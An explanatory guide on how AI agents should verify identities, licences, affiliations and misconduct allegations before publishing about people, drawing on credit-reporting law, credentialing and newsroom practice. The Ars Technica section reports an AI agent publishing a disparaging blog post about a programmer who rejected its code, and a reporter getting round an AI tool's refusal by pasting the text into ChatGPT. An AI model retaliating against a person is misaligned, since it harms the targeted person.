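The answer depends heavily on *N*. CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, cites estimates of more than 30,000 people named James Smith in the United States and as many as 125,000 named David Smith. Putting those numbers into the formula gives very different results from the example of 200:

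| What matches | 200 people | 30,000 people | 125,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.0008% |
| Name and birth year | 23% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Name, birth year and month | 78% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Name and full birth date | 99% | 42% | 15% |

An agent searching the whole country for a David Smith could match the name and exact birth date and still have the wrong person five times out of six. A middle name or a past address would rule out more of the other David Smiths.

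The calculation rests on assumptions that often fail:

- One of the 200 has to be the convicted person. A visitor from another state could have the same name, or someone may have given the police a false one.
- Each of the 200 has to be equally likely. If the court record describes a bridge engineer and the subject is the only bridge engineer among them, the odds improve a great deal. If the subject was living abroad at the time, they collapse.
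- The birth years have to be evenly spread. Names go in and out of fashion, and if all 200 people were born within the same 15 years, a matching year gives only about 7% and a matching date about 96%.
- Both dates have to be correct and to come from separate places. An agent may have taken the subject's birth date from a website that had already mixed up the two people. The dates will then match perfectly and prove nothing.

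Extra details also have to be independent of one another. A father and son may share a first name, a middle name and an address, so matching the middle name and address adds almost nothing to matching the first name.

Even 99% leaves many errors when an agent works at scale. If it attaches 10,000 convictions to people using matches of this quality, about 90 will belong to someone else.

An agent that matches on names alone will also misidentify Hispanic, Asian and Black Americans more often than non-Hispanic white Americans, because people in these groups are more likely to share a surname. The CFPB cites a study of the 2010 census in which 26 surnames covered a quarter of Hispanic Americans, while it took 319 to cover a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans.

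### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

In 1970, Congress addressed this problem for one type of business with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the reports that lenders, landlords and employers buy about people. A senator who introduced an early version in 1968 gave the example of a deserving person denied credit because of something a namesake did. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires whoever prepares such a report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the individual.

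The duty concerns procedures, so a company with good procedures may not be liable for an occasional wrong report. But "maximum possible accuracy" is a demanding goal, and the CFPB interpreted it to include making sure the information is about the right person.

Only a *consumer reporting agency* owes this duty. Roughly, that means a business that regularly collects or evaluates information about people to supply reports that others use to decide on credit, insurance, jobs or housing. A newspaper is not one, and the operator of an agent that posts public profiles of engineers probably isn't either. But the Act might well apply if the operator sold the same profiles to employers for screening applicants.

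The best-known case on matching by name concerned TransUnion, one of the three nationwide credit bureaus. It sold a service that compared people with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the software compared only first and last names. If they matched, the credit report called the person a "potential match". Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on February 27, 2011, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Circuit Split*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The dealer ran a credit check and refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead.

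TransUnion had already lost a similar case in 2010, brought by Sandra Cortez. The company's own files showed that the alert on her report was about somebody else, but its software did not check them. A federal appeals court held that comparing names alone did not satisfy the Act. In 2020 another appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against TransUnion in Ramirez's case, and found the violation wilful because the company had kept using such software after losing to Cortez.

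The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2021 by five votes to four, on the separate question of who could sue. Ramirez represented a class of 8,185 people whose files contained the alert. According to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, TransUnion had sent third parties misleading reports about only 1,853 of them. The majority held that the others had suffered no concrete harm, and compared an alert that stays in a file to a defamatory letter that never leaves a desk drawer. The comparison suits agents quite well, since a wrong match in an agent's working notes does little harm until the agent publishes it.

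TransUnion also argued that "potential match" was misleading but not literally false. The majority replied that the harm was close enough to the harm from defamation for the 1,853 people to sue, even though the label expressed doubt.

In its 2021 opinion, the CFPB went further than these cases, declaring that matching on names alone is never a reasonable procedure under the Act. If a database contains only names, the company has to find other identifying information or leave the item out. When it announced the opinion, the CFPB warned that even matching on a name and birth date could lead to mistaken identity. In 2019, it had settled with a background-screening company that matched criminal records on a name and either a birth date or an address.

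The CFPB withdrew that opinion on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, so it no longer represents the regulator's position. The Act has not changed and the Cortez ruling still stands, so a company that went back to matching on names alone would be taking a considerable risk.

No court appears to have decided whether the Act covers profiles written by AI. The closest case is *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, which two job applicants filed in California in January 2026. Eightfold sells software that helps employers assess applicants. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labels some people "team player" or "introvert".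 The plaintiffs say applicants have no real chance to review or dispute these reports.

Eightfold denies the allegations, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* reports. The case has since moved to federal court. In April the company asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). No ruling had been reported at the time of writing. Even if the applicants won on every claim, we might learn little about accuracy, because their federal claims mainly concern disclosure, consent and the right to dispute a report, although they also allege that some of the underlying data is wrong.

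An older case involved profiles that software compiled without generative AI. Thomas Robins sued the people-search website Spokeo under the Act's accuracy clause, alleging that its profile wrongly said he was married, was well off and had a graduate degree. He was out of work and argued that the errors made him look overqualified. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2016 for a closer look at whether he had suffered concrete harm, and an appeals court decided the next year that he could proceed.

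An agent could also borrow the Act's rule on interviews. When a background report includes damaging information from an interview with a neighbour, friend or associate, the U.S. Code requires reasonable procedures to confirm it with another source who has independent and direct knowledge, unless the person interviewed is the best possible source. Two web pages that repeat the same rumour would not pass this test, because neither author has direct knowledge.

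### How hospitals check credentials

Hospitals check qualifications more carefully than most employers, because a doctor with false ones can kill a patient. They rely on *primary-source verification*, which means asking whoever issued a credential to confirm it instead of trusting the applicant's copy. When a surgeon applies to operate at a hospital, staff confirm the degree with the medical school, the training with the residency programme and the licence with the state medical board. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has long required hospitals to look at the applicant's photo identification as well. Without that step, an impostor could be approved using a real surgeon's records.

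Hospitals don't always have to contact the original institution, because the Joint Commission accepts a few databases that collect information directly from the issuers, such as the American Medical Association's physician file for degrees and residencies. A CV, a social-media profile or a biography in a conference programme doesn't count, because the applicant probably wrote it. An agent can easily find the claim that Quill has a doctorate on five pages that all copied it from her own website.

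A hospital must query the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, when a doctor applies and at least every two years afterwards. The public can't search it for individual doctors. An agent that has checked every open source still knows less than the hospital does, so it shouldn't write that a surgeon has "a clean record".

Verification also goes out of date. Since 2025, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits American health plans, has let plans rely on a licence check for 120 days when credentialing a doctor, down from 180. Nobody has set such a limit for agents, but an agent that verified Quill's licence in March should check it again before reusing the result in December, particularly as a new search takes almost no effort.

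Health plans have a separate duty to keep their directories of doctors correct. Under the No Surprises Act, a federal law whose directory rules took effect in 2022, most private plans must:

- verify the information in the directory at least every 90 days
- have a procedure for removing doctors whose details they can't verify
- update an entry within two business days of receiving new information from the doctor
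- answer a member's question about whether a doctor belongs to the plan's network within one business day

If a health plan's directory wrongly lists a doctor as in-network and a patient relies on it, the plan can charge the patient only what an in-network visit would have cost. The plan pays for its own mistake, so it has a reason to check the listings. An operator whose agent publishes a directory usually has no such incentive unless someone sues.

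Updating a directory on a schedule does not guarantee that it is accurate, and directories in general have a poor record. In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called 120 mental-health providers listed by Medicare Advantage plans, which follow different directory rules, and got an appointment only 18% of the time. Some numbers did not work, and some providers were not taking patients or were outside the network. An agent should treat a health plan's directory as a lead to follow up, even if the plan has recently updated it.

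### Reading a public register

For many professions, the primary source is free to search. State medical boards in the United States list the doctors they license, and the courts or bar associations that license lawyers do the same. BrokerCheck, run by the industry regulator FINRA, covers stockbrokers. Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) has a single register for the whole country. An agent can search most of these in seconds, but it can easily infer too much from the results.

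The current status is usually the most reliable item in a register entry, but an agent should still read it carefully. "Inactive", "lapsed", "retired", "suspended" and "revoked" mean different things, and only the last two normally imply that a regulator acted against someone. "Quill lost her licence" would be false if she let it lapse when she retired. In Britain, a doctor can be on the GMC's register without a licence to practise, so being on the register doesn't show that a doctor may treat patients. An entry shows the status only on the day of the search, so the agent should save a dated copy.

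*Past discipline* is harder to check. Some registers show old sanctions permanently, others remove them after a time, and many leave out confidential settlements and open complaints. A clean register therefore supports the claim "The board's public register shows no disciplinary action", but not "Quill has never been disciplined". The opposite mistake is just as easy to make on BrokerCheck, where the disclosures include unproven customer complaints that the broker denies. An agent that counts every disclosure as misconduct will defame some honest brokers.

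In the United States, a state medical licence generally covers medicine and surgery as a whole, so it doesn't show that a doctor trained as a surgeon. Board certification in a specialty comes from separate private organisations. The best known are the 24 member boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), but osteopathic doctors have their own boards, and some boards with impressive names belong to neither system. "Board-certified" therefore means little unless the agent knows which board certified the doctor.

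*Jurisdiction* matters because most American licences are valid in only one state. Quill could have no licence in Ohio but a valid one in Michigan, where she works. People generally need a licence where they practise, but there are exceptions. For example, a surgeon at a federal Veterans Affairs hospital in Ohio can work there with a licence from any state.

A register is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In January 2023, American prosecutors charged 25 people over a scheme in which Florida nursing schools sold more than 7,600 fake diplomas. About 2,400 of the buyers passed the national licensing exam, and many obtained real licences. The state board would have correctly confirmed that these nurses were licensed, and the school would have confirmed their diplomas because it took part in the fraud. An agent could not reasonably be expected to uncover this, and a court would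 probably not find it negligent for trusting the register. But the licence showed only that the board had granted it, so the agent would have had no grounds to add that the nurse was "fully trained".

Finally, the agent should check that the entry is for the right person. Many registers don't publish birth dates, but comparing licence numbers, middle names, universities and graduation years often works just as well. American doctors also have a ten-digit National Provider Identifier, which helps to connect records from different places. However, having an identifier doesn't show that a doctor is licensed, and doctors supply much of the information in the identifier database themselves.

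### False denials of a licence

Calling a licensed person unlicensed is among the most damaging mistakes an agent can make about a qualification. American law traditionally treats attacks on a person's fitness for their profession as defamation *per se*, which means it presumes harm. A false claim that Quill is unlicensed attacks her fitness very directly, because if it were true, clients might not legally be able to hire her. The claim may also accuse her of a crime, which is another category of defamation *per se*, because practising without a licence is an offence in many professions.

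Courts are often more forgiving of milder criticism. In New York, for example, an accusation that a professional made a single mistake usually doesn't qualify for the presumption, because readers know that competent people make mistakes. An accusation that a professional has no licence is different, because the job can't be done without one. Even where *Gertz* requires proof of actual injury, a surgeon or an engineer who has lost a client over the claim may have little difficulty proving it.

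The opposite error, saying that someone has a licence they don't have, is less likely to lead to a libel suit but can still do harm. Readers may hire the person for work that person can't do safely. The subject can also get into trouble, because many states restrict who may use a professional title. Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he wrote to officials about the timing of traffic lights and described himself as an engineer. He had an engineering degree but no Oregon licence. He sued, and a federal judge held that the state could not stop him from using the word. If an agent had given him the title, he might have had to explain to the board that he had never claimed it.

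### Affiliations and false endorsement

Official company filings can confirm a board seat, but they don't always show which of several namesakes holds it. In Britain, Companies House lists the directors of every company and publishes the month and year of each one's birth, but not the day. In the example of 200 namesakes, a match on month and year gives a 78% probability that the director is the right person, which is too low to justify linking someone to a bankrupt company. The filings may also be false, because identity checks became compulsory for new directors only in November 2025, and before that a fraudster could easily name a stranger as a director.

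Companies are slow to take former employees off their websites, and former employees are slow to update their profiles. If Harrow Bridges still lists Quill as an engineer but she writes on her own page that she left in May, the agent can ask Quill or the company. It should not choose whichever page ranks higher in the search results. If there is no time to ask, it can write "Harrow Bridges' website listed Quill as an engineer on December 1", which is accurate and lets readers judge how current the information is.

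A false affiliation often makes a false accusation believable. ChatGPT falsely claimed that Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation while serving as its treasurer. The story depended on that role, since few people would believe that an outsider had access to the accounts. A checker who looked up the foundation's officers would have found that Walters wasn't the treasurer, without having to investigate the embezzlement claim.

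An affiliation claimed in marketing can also be a *false endorsement*. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main American trademark statute, prohibits false statements in commerce that are likely to confuse people about whether someone is connected with a business or approves of its products. Suppose Harrow Bridges' agent writes a brochure that lists Quill as a "technical adviser" because she once spoke at a company event. She would struggle to show that such a flattering description was defamatory, but it could lead clients to believe that she vouches for the firm's bridges.

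Celebrities bring most endorsement claims, because plaintiffs generally have to show that the confusion harmed a commercial interest. An engineer who sells her own consulting services might have such an interest. Someone with no commercial reputation may do better under state laws against using a person's name in advertising without consent. Some of these laws don't require confusion.

Software that fills in listings automatically can imply false affiliations on a large scale. In 2020, restaurants brought a class action against the delivery company Grubhub, alleging that it had listed restaurants without permission and made them look like its partners. An agent that builds a page of "our experts" or "participating doctors" from public web pages would be doing much the same thing with people. Before it adds a name, it needs evidence that the person agreed to appear there, which checking their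 qualifications won't provide.

### Looking up a surgeon

Suppose an agent has drafted the sentence "Dr X is a board-certified surgeon at Hospital Y", and the hospital is in Ohio. The sentence contains several claims: that Dr X has a medical licence, trained as a surgeon, holds a current certificate from a recognised board, and now works at Hospital Y. It also implies that all of this is true of one person. The agent could check these claims as follows.

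1. *Decide who Dr X is.* The agent starts with the page that led it to Dr X and collects details other than the name, such as a middle name, a medical school, a graduation year or a provider number. If it has only a name, it stops here and asks the operator for more.
2. *Find the licence.* It searches the Ohio medical board's register, reads the status and any public disciplinary documents, and saves a dated copy. If Hospital Y belongs to Veterans Affairs, it searches other states as well.
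3. *Find the certificate.* It looks up Dr X through the ABMS, then through the osteopathic boards if necessary. It notes the name of the board and whether the certificate is current. Several boards certify surgeons of one kind or another, so "certified by the American Board of Surgery" is better than "board-certified", if that is what the record shows.
4. *Confirm the hospital.* Hospital Y's own staff directory is the obvious place to look. Surgeons often operate at hospitals that don't employ them, so "at Hospital Y" is safer than "employed by Hospital Y" unless the hospital confirms the job. A health plan's directory or a review site is not enough.
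5. *Compare the people.* The agent checks that the licence, the certificate and the staff page share details that would be unlikely to match by chance. Bing had accurate facts about both Battles and went wrong at this step. If the licence belongs to someone who graduated in 1988 and the certificate to someone who graduated in 2011, the agent may have found two surgeons.
6. *Write only what survived.* If everything matches, the sentence can go out, preferably with the name of the board. If the certificate has expired, "board-certified" comes out. The agent has no need to announce the expiry in a routine profile.

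The hardest case is when a register has no entry for Dr X. The agent may have misspelled the name or searched the wrong state's register. Dr X may have qualified under a former name. The register may be slow to update, or the website may have failed and returned an empty page.

A rough calculation shows how likely such explanations are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people whom hospitals list as surgeons has no licence, a rate that is surely too high, and that the agent's search misses 3% of real licences. Among 100,000 listed surgeons, the search would find no entry for 3,097 people, of whom 100 are unlicensed and 2,997 are licensed. Only about 3% of the people without an entry would be unlicensed.

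If an agent finds no entry for Dr X in the Ohio register, it must not write "Dr X is not licensed". It also shouldn't publish "The Ohio register has no entry for Dr X", although that is true, because most readers would take it to mean the same thing. The agent should first try other spellings, former names and neighbouring states. If it still finds nothing, it should leave the licence out of the article and privately tell the operator which registers it searched, on which date and under which names. It should also leave out "board-certified" unless it has confirmed the certificate separately. If the hospital's staff page supports it, the agent can write "Hospital Y lists Dr X among its surgeons."

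If the article is meant to establish whether Dr X has a licence, the agent can ask the board directly. A written reply that the board has never licensed Dr X is much stronger evidence than a search with no results, provided the question identified the right person. It still doesn't rule out a licence from another state. Publishing the reply would also amount to accusing Dr X of misconduct, so Dr X should have a chance to respond first.

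## Checking allegations of misconduct

A licensing board can confirm that Marta Quill is an engineer, but most accusations of misconduct have no official record to settle them. Journalists break such an accusation into small factual claims, look for a document or a witness to support each one, and ask the accused person for an answer before publishing.

### Listing and tracing the facts

Fact-checkers at magazines such as *The New Yorker* mark every word or phrase in a draft that could be wrong, including names, dates and facts that a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Quill faked the load tests again" implies that somebody was supposed to run load tests, that the reported results did not come from real tests, that Quill was responsible and knew the results were fake, and that she had done this before. The writer gives the checker notes, recordings, documents and phone numbers, and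 the checker goes back to the original sources in case the writer misheard or misread them.

A source's job title doesn't show how the source knows something. The Online News Association, a professional body for digital journalists, recommends asking "How do you know that?", since even senior officials jump to conclusions or pass on what a subordinate told them. Suppose a city official accuses Quill of faking the tests. He is a first-hand source if he examined the test data, but if he read a memo, the reporter needs to get the memo and then talk to its author. The Society of Professional Journalists also tells American reporters in its code to use original sources whenever possible.

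*Standards & Values*, Reuters' handbook, tells staff to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and to try to disprove stories they have started themselves. A reporter trying to disprove the accusation against Quill might ask the laboratory whether it booked her tests, or find out whether she was working on the bridge that month. An agent that searches only for "Quill faked tests" will mostly find pages that support the accusation.

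### Whether two sources are independent

Reuters prefers two or more sources to one, and publishes a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation. A second source helps much less if it got the information from the first.

Suppose an agent starts with a 10% probability that Quill faked the tests. A source of moderate quality would accuse her 80% of the time if she did it and 10% of the time if she didn't. One accusation multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of 47%. An independent accusation from another source of the same quality raises it to 88%. If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 47%, and ten more copies would not change it. If there is an even chance that the second source copied, the probability is about 59%.

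Copies often share an odd phrase, a misspelt name or a wrong date. Two newspapers may also credit the same news agency. When an agent can't tell where a page's information came from, it should count that page and the others making the same claim as one source. Two former colleagues who both heard about Quill from the same personnel manager also count as one source.

### The right of reply

The *right of reply* is the practice of asking a person to respond to an allegation against them before publishing it, and reporting their answer. This is fair to the person and catches errors, since they often have documents that nobody else does.

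British broadcasters have a fairly firm version of this rule. The regulator Ofcom's broadcasting code (2017) says that if a programme alleges wrongdoing or incompetence, those concerned should normally get an "appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". If they decline, the programme should make that clear, and give their explanation where leaving it out would be unfair. Ofcom's *Guidance notes on Section Seven* add that people need enough information about the arguments and evidence. The BBC's guidelines also require a record of whom its staff approached, when, and what each side said. Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), a consultation draft published in July, says that the fairness rules will also apply to the BBC's websites and social media posts where Ofcom considers them relevant.

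British newspapers have more freedom. The code written by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) requires care over accuracy and a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies, but no general duty to contact people first. IPSO's *Do journalists have to contact people before they publish a story*, from the regulator that enforces the code, explains that failing to contact someone is unlikely to matter when an article reports facts already in the public domain, such as a recent court case, but can breach the accuracy clause in other stories. *PCC*, a report on Journalism.co.uk, describes a ruling by IPSO's predecessor that a magazine should have contacted the other side in a bitter dispute, because it had relied mainly on the account of one woman who had supplied no documents.

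A request for comment can fail to expose a false allegation if it is too vague. In November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published a student's account of a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. Its reporter had asked the fraternity to comment on allegations of gang rape without giving the date or details. The fraternity later said it had held no social event that weekend. *Rolling Stone* retracted the article in 2015, after a review by Columbia Journalism School found failures at nearly every stage. The next year a jury awarded $3 million to a university administrator whom the article had portrayed as indifferent.

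One reason not to ask the subject about an allegation is that, with advance warning, they may destroy evidence or put pressure on a witness. Newspapers also worry about injunctions. These reasons apply mainly to investigations that uncover something new, so an agent compiling profiles from public web pages can rarely rely on them.

### Review by a second person

A colleague who did not write the story can spot assumptions that its author no longer notices, but somebody has to act on that colleague's doubts. One of *Rolling Stone*'s fact-checkers questioned a quotation because it came only from the student and not from the friend who had supposedly said it, yet the magazine printed it.

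The reviewer also needs access to the evidence. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had one of the world's largest fact-checking departments, yet for years it published articles that its reporter Claas Relotius had partly or wholly invented. Checkers compared his articles with reference works and documents but rarely called the people he wrote about. Another reporter, Juan Moreno, exposed him in 2018 by tracking down people Relotius claimed to have interviewed, who said they had never met him. An agent that checks a draft against only the writer's notes could miss fabrications in the same way.

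### "Dismissed for fraud"

Suppose an agent has drafted the sentence "Marta Quill was dismissed for fraud". The sentence doesn't identify who dismissed her, so the agent should first find out. The draft makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The *dismissal* is the easiest to prove. A dismissal letter, a statement from Harrow Bridges or an employment tribunal's judgment would prove it. Her name disappearing from the staff page isn't enough, because she could have resigned, retired or reached the end of a contract. A settlement may even record that she left by agreement after the company tried to dismiss her.

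The *reason* is what the employer decided at the time, so the best evidence is again the letter or the record of the disciplinary hearing. These often use a broad term such as "gross misconduct", which covers anything from theft to fighting. A colleague who was not at the hearing can usually only infer the reason from what happened before it.

The word *fraud* implies dishonesty, and a reader will assume that the dismissed employee committed it. A criminal conviction for fraud would support the word, as would a civil judgment that she deceived somebody for gain. An employment tribunal's ruling that her dismissal was fair might not, because a company can be wrong about what she did and still have dismissed her fairly. Under a test that British tribunals have used since 1978, the employer has to show that it genuinely believed in the employee's guilt, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable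 investigation.

Suppose the agent has a letter from Harrow Bridges dismissing Quill for "gross misconduct" over the Tarn Street load tests. When the agent's operator asks her about it, she says she resigned two days before the date on the letter and attaches an email to prove it. The operator should ask the company about the email. If the two sides still disagree, the evidence supports at most "Harrow Bridges says it dismissed Quill for gross misconduct; she says she had already resigned." This statement no longer includes the word "fraud", but it is still damaging, and under the repetition rule the operator may have to prove more than the letter's existence. It would therefore be better to leave the dispute out of a routine profile.

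### Wikipedia's rules on living people

Wikipedia's volunteers work more like an agent than newspaper reporters do. They write mostly from published sources, and their additions can go online without an editor's approval. In May 2005 an anonymous user added a hoax to the article about the American journalist John Seigenthaler, suggesting that he had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The hoax stayed online for about four months. By the end of that year, volunteers had begun to write a policy on biographies of living persons.

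The policy requires editors to remove contentious material about a living person immediately, without waiting for a discussion, if it has no source or a poor one. This applies to praise as well as criticism. Anyone who wants to restore the material has to show that it complies. An agent could apply the same rule to its own drafts by deleting every damaging sentence it can't source.

For a well-known politician, Wikipedia's policy allows an allegation if several reliable publications have reported it. If the politician has denied it, the article should include the denial. Editors must be more cautious about people who are not public figures, and seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that such a person has committed or been accused of a crime unless a court has convicted them. Wikipedia may therefore leave out an accurate report of an arrest that a newspaper could lawfully print.

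Wikipedia also tells editors not to rely on court records alone to support claims about living people. This seems to conflict with the advice in earlier sections to open the judgment, but it sensibly guards against amateurs misreading a legal document or attaching it to a namesake. An agent can make both mistakes. It should still open the record to check news reports. But if it finds an accusation against a private person in a court file and no serious publication has covered it, the agent probably shouldn't be the first to report it.

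### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

An AI agent disparaged the programmer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post after he rejected its code. On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the Ars article attributed statements to Shambaugh's blog that do not appear there. One was a supposed prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", which he had never written or said. Techdirt quotes him as saying Ars had not contacted him.

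Shambaugh's blog blocks AI systems from collecting its text. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, Shambaugh guessed that the writers had used an AI tool that could not read the page and made something up. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives a different explanation from Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. Edwards said he was in bed with COVID and a fever when he tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from the post. The tool refused because the post mentioned harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words.

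If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had the real text, so giving a model the source does not guarantee accurate quotation. Shambaugh was right that nobody had checked the result, and Edwards acknowledged that he had not compared the quotations with the blog post. Searching the post for each quotation would have taken less than a minute and found no match. Reuters treats quotations as "sacrosanct" and allows only the removal of redundant words, which makes this check almost mechanical. Edwards said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had played no part in the error.

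Ars withdrew the article, on the day of publication according to 404 Media and two days later according to TheWrap. On February 15 the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a note calling the episode "a serious failure of our standards". He apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards by the end of the month.

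In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh regards this response as an example of accountability working, because Ars had a reputation to lose and readers knew whom to blame. But he asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had retracted the article. Some people had already concluded that the underlying story was false, when the problem was the quotations.

Other newsrooms have made similar mistakes. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a quotation in *The New York Times* attributed to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views. In an earlier case, a reporter at a Wyoming newspaper published fake quotations from the state's governor, whose staff learned of them only when someone phoned to ask. The governor's spokesman said in an email that one of them appeared to join invented words to a real passage from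 a press release (Associated Press report, republished by Fortune, 2024). A checker therefore has to match the whole quotation, since searching for its first few words might find the press release and seem to confirm the rest.

Some quotations are attributed to people who don't exist. Techdirt's *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026) names five such people, whom a site called News-USA Today quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Before comparing a quotation with its source, an agent should confirm through the organisation that the speaker is real.

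### Newsroom rules on AI-generated text

Newsrooms differ on how much AI they allow. Ars bans AI-generated material unless it is clearly labelled and used for demonstration. Tobitt reports that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against the site's policy. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, promises to disclose any meaningful use of AI in its reporting and does not let AI replace its journalists' reporting and judgement. The *AI Editorial Policy* (2025) of The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, holds staff responsible for everything they publish.

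Rules like Ars's mainly govern who writes the published text. Edwards insisted that he and Orland had written their article, and the invented words entered it through research. A rule that every quotation must match its source would have covered those words, however the reporter obtained them.

Few of these rules cover publication without human review. Poynter's *Public AI ethics guidelines* (2025), a template from an American journalism institute that newsrooms can adapt, allows it for material such as chatbot responses. It says the tools should have clear safeguards and verified training material, and editors should monitor them regularly. That may be adequate for a chatbot that answers questions about a newspaper's recipes, but monitoring might catch an error in an accusation against Quill only after her clients had read it.

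### Which checks an agent can do

An agent can do the clerical parts of this work well, perhaps better than a tired reporter. It can list the assertions in a draft, open every cited document, check every date and compare quotations character by character. It can also trace a story back through the pages that copied it, look for a later acquittal and save a copy of everything it used.

Judging a witness is much harder, even for reporters. A 2006 review of about 200 studies found that people told lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reporters' advantage over an agent is that they may have known a source for years, can meet her and ask who else was in the room, and can promise to protect her identity. A frightened employee has little reason to trust such a promise from software whose operator she can't identify. An agent can collect her statement and look for contradictions,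 but a person should decide whether to rely on it.

Guilty and innocent people both deny accusations, so a bare denial is weak evidence either way. A denial with a checkable detail, such as "I was in hospital that week", is more useful. An agent could mistakenly drop a true accusation after one confident email, or add the denial to the end of an article without investigating it. It should follow up every checkable detail in a reply, then pass any remaining disagreement to a human editor. If there is no editor, it should leave the allegation out.

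### Automated requests for comment

Agents can send requests for comment with very little effort, which could easily make the right of reply worthless. Suppose 200 agents are writing about the Tarn Street bridge and each emails Quill a list of questions. If each reply took ten minutes, she would need about 33 hours to answer them all. She would probably ignore most of them, or take them for a scam. If every agent then wrote that she "did not respond to a request for comment", readers might think she was hiding something.

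Asking about an allegation can also spread it. If an agent writes to Harrow Bridges' general inbox to ask whether Quill faked the tests, whoever opens the message learns of the allegation, and that can count as publication in defamation law. A reply may come from an impostor, a risk Reuters warns its journalists about, so an agent that accepts an answer from an unfamiliar address could publish a false confession.

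An agent should ask the subject for comment only when a serious allegation has passed every other check and the operator intends to publish it. Before asking, it should look for a statement the subject has already made. The request should go to a private address, name a responsible person the subject can phone, set out the allegation and the evidence in full, and allow a realistic time to answer. A human should read the reply. If none comes, the agent should not treat the silence as an admission or even as a refusal to comment, because it may not know whether the subject saw the email.

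## Automated checking, claim by claim

Developers have automated much of the clerical side of fact-checking. The usual program splits a draft into single claims, searches for evidence on each one, and keeps or rejects it. Researchers built most of these programs to score AI models, not to screen what a website publishes. A program can estimate a model's average accuracy well and still often misjudge individual sentences, such as one that accuses somebody of fraud.

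### The standard pipeline

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the design formally. A model turns each sentence into claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. For each claim *c*ᵢ, a search program returns a set of passages *E*ᵢ, and another model reads the claim with its passages and labels it "supported" or "not supported". An agent that publishes also has to put full names into the claims before searching and decide what to do with the labels.

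| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | A draft | A list of single claims | The list omits a claim |
| Resolve | Claims containing "she" or "the firm" | Claims containing full names | The program picks the wrong name, or several people share it |
| Search | One claim | Passages from pages or records | The search misses the right page or finds a namesake |
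| Judge | The claim and the passages | A label | The passage covers the topic but doesn't support the claim |
| Act | Labelled claims | Text to publish | A rewrite introduces a new error |

Suppose an agent drafts this sentence: "Marta Quill joined Harrow Bridges in 2015 after finishing her doctorate, and she reportedly faked load tests there." The splitter should list at least four claims: that Quill joined the firm in 2015, has a doctorate, finished it before joining, and faked load tests there.

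Splitters rarely invent claims, but they often miss some. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had two people review 1,379 claims that a model had extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, at least one in each of 62 overviews. A missed claim is never checked, and it stays in the text if the agent edits its original draft instead of rebuilding it from approved claims.

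The splitter's instructions can also make it leave out claims that need checking. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which language models write encyclopedias, has its splitter skip "opinions, hedged language, and vague statements". That rule is reasonable for scoring an encyclopedia, but it could drop the accusation against Quill because of the word "reportedly". An agent's splitter should list the accusation without its hedge and, separately, the claim that somebody reported it.

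Splitting can also cut off a qualifier. "Two of Quill's bridges failed inspection before she took over the project" might become "Two of Quill's bridges failed inspection", which makes her seem responsible for someone else's work. *TriQua* (2026) tries to prevent this by storing each fact together with its qualifiers.

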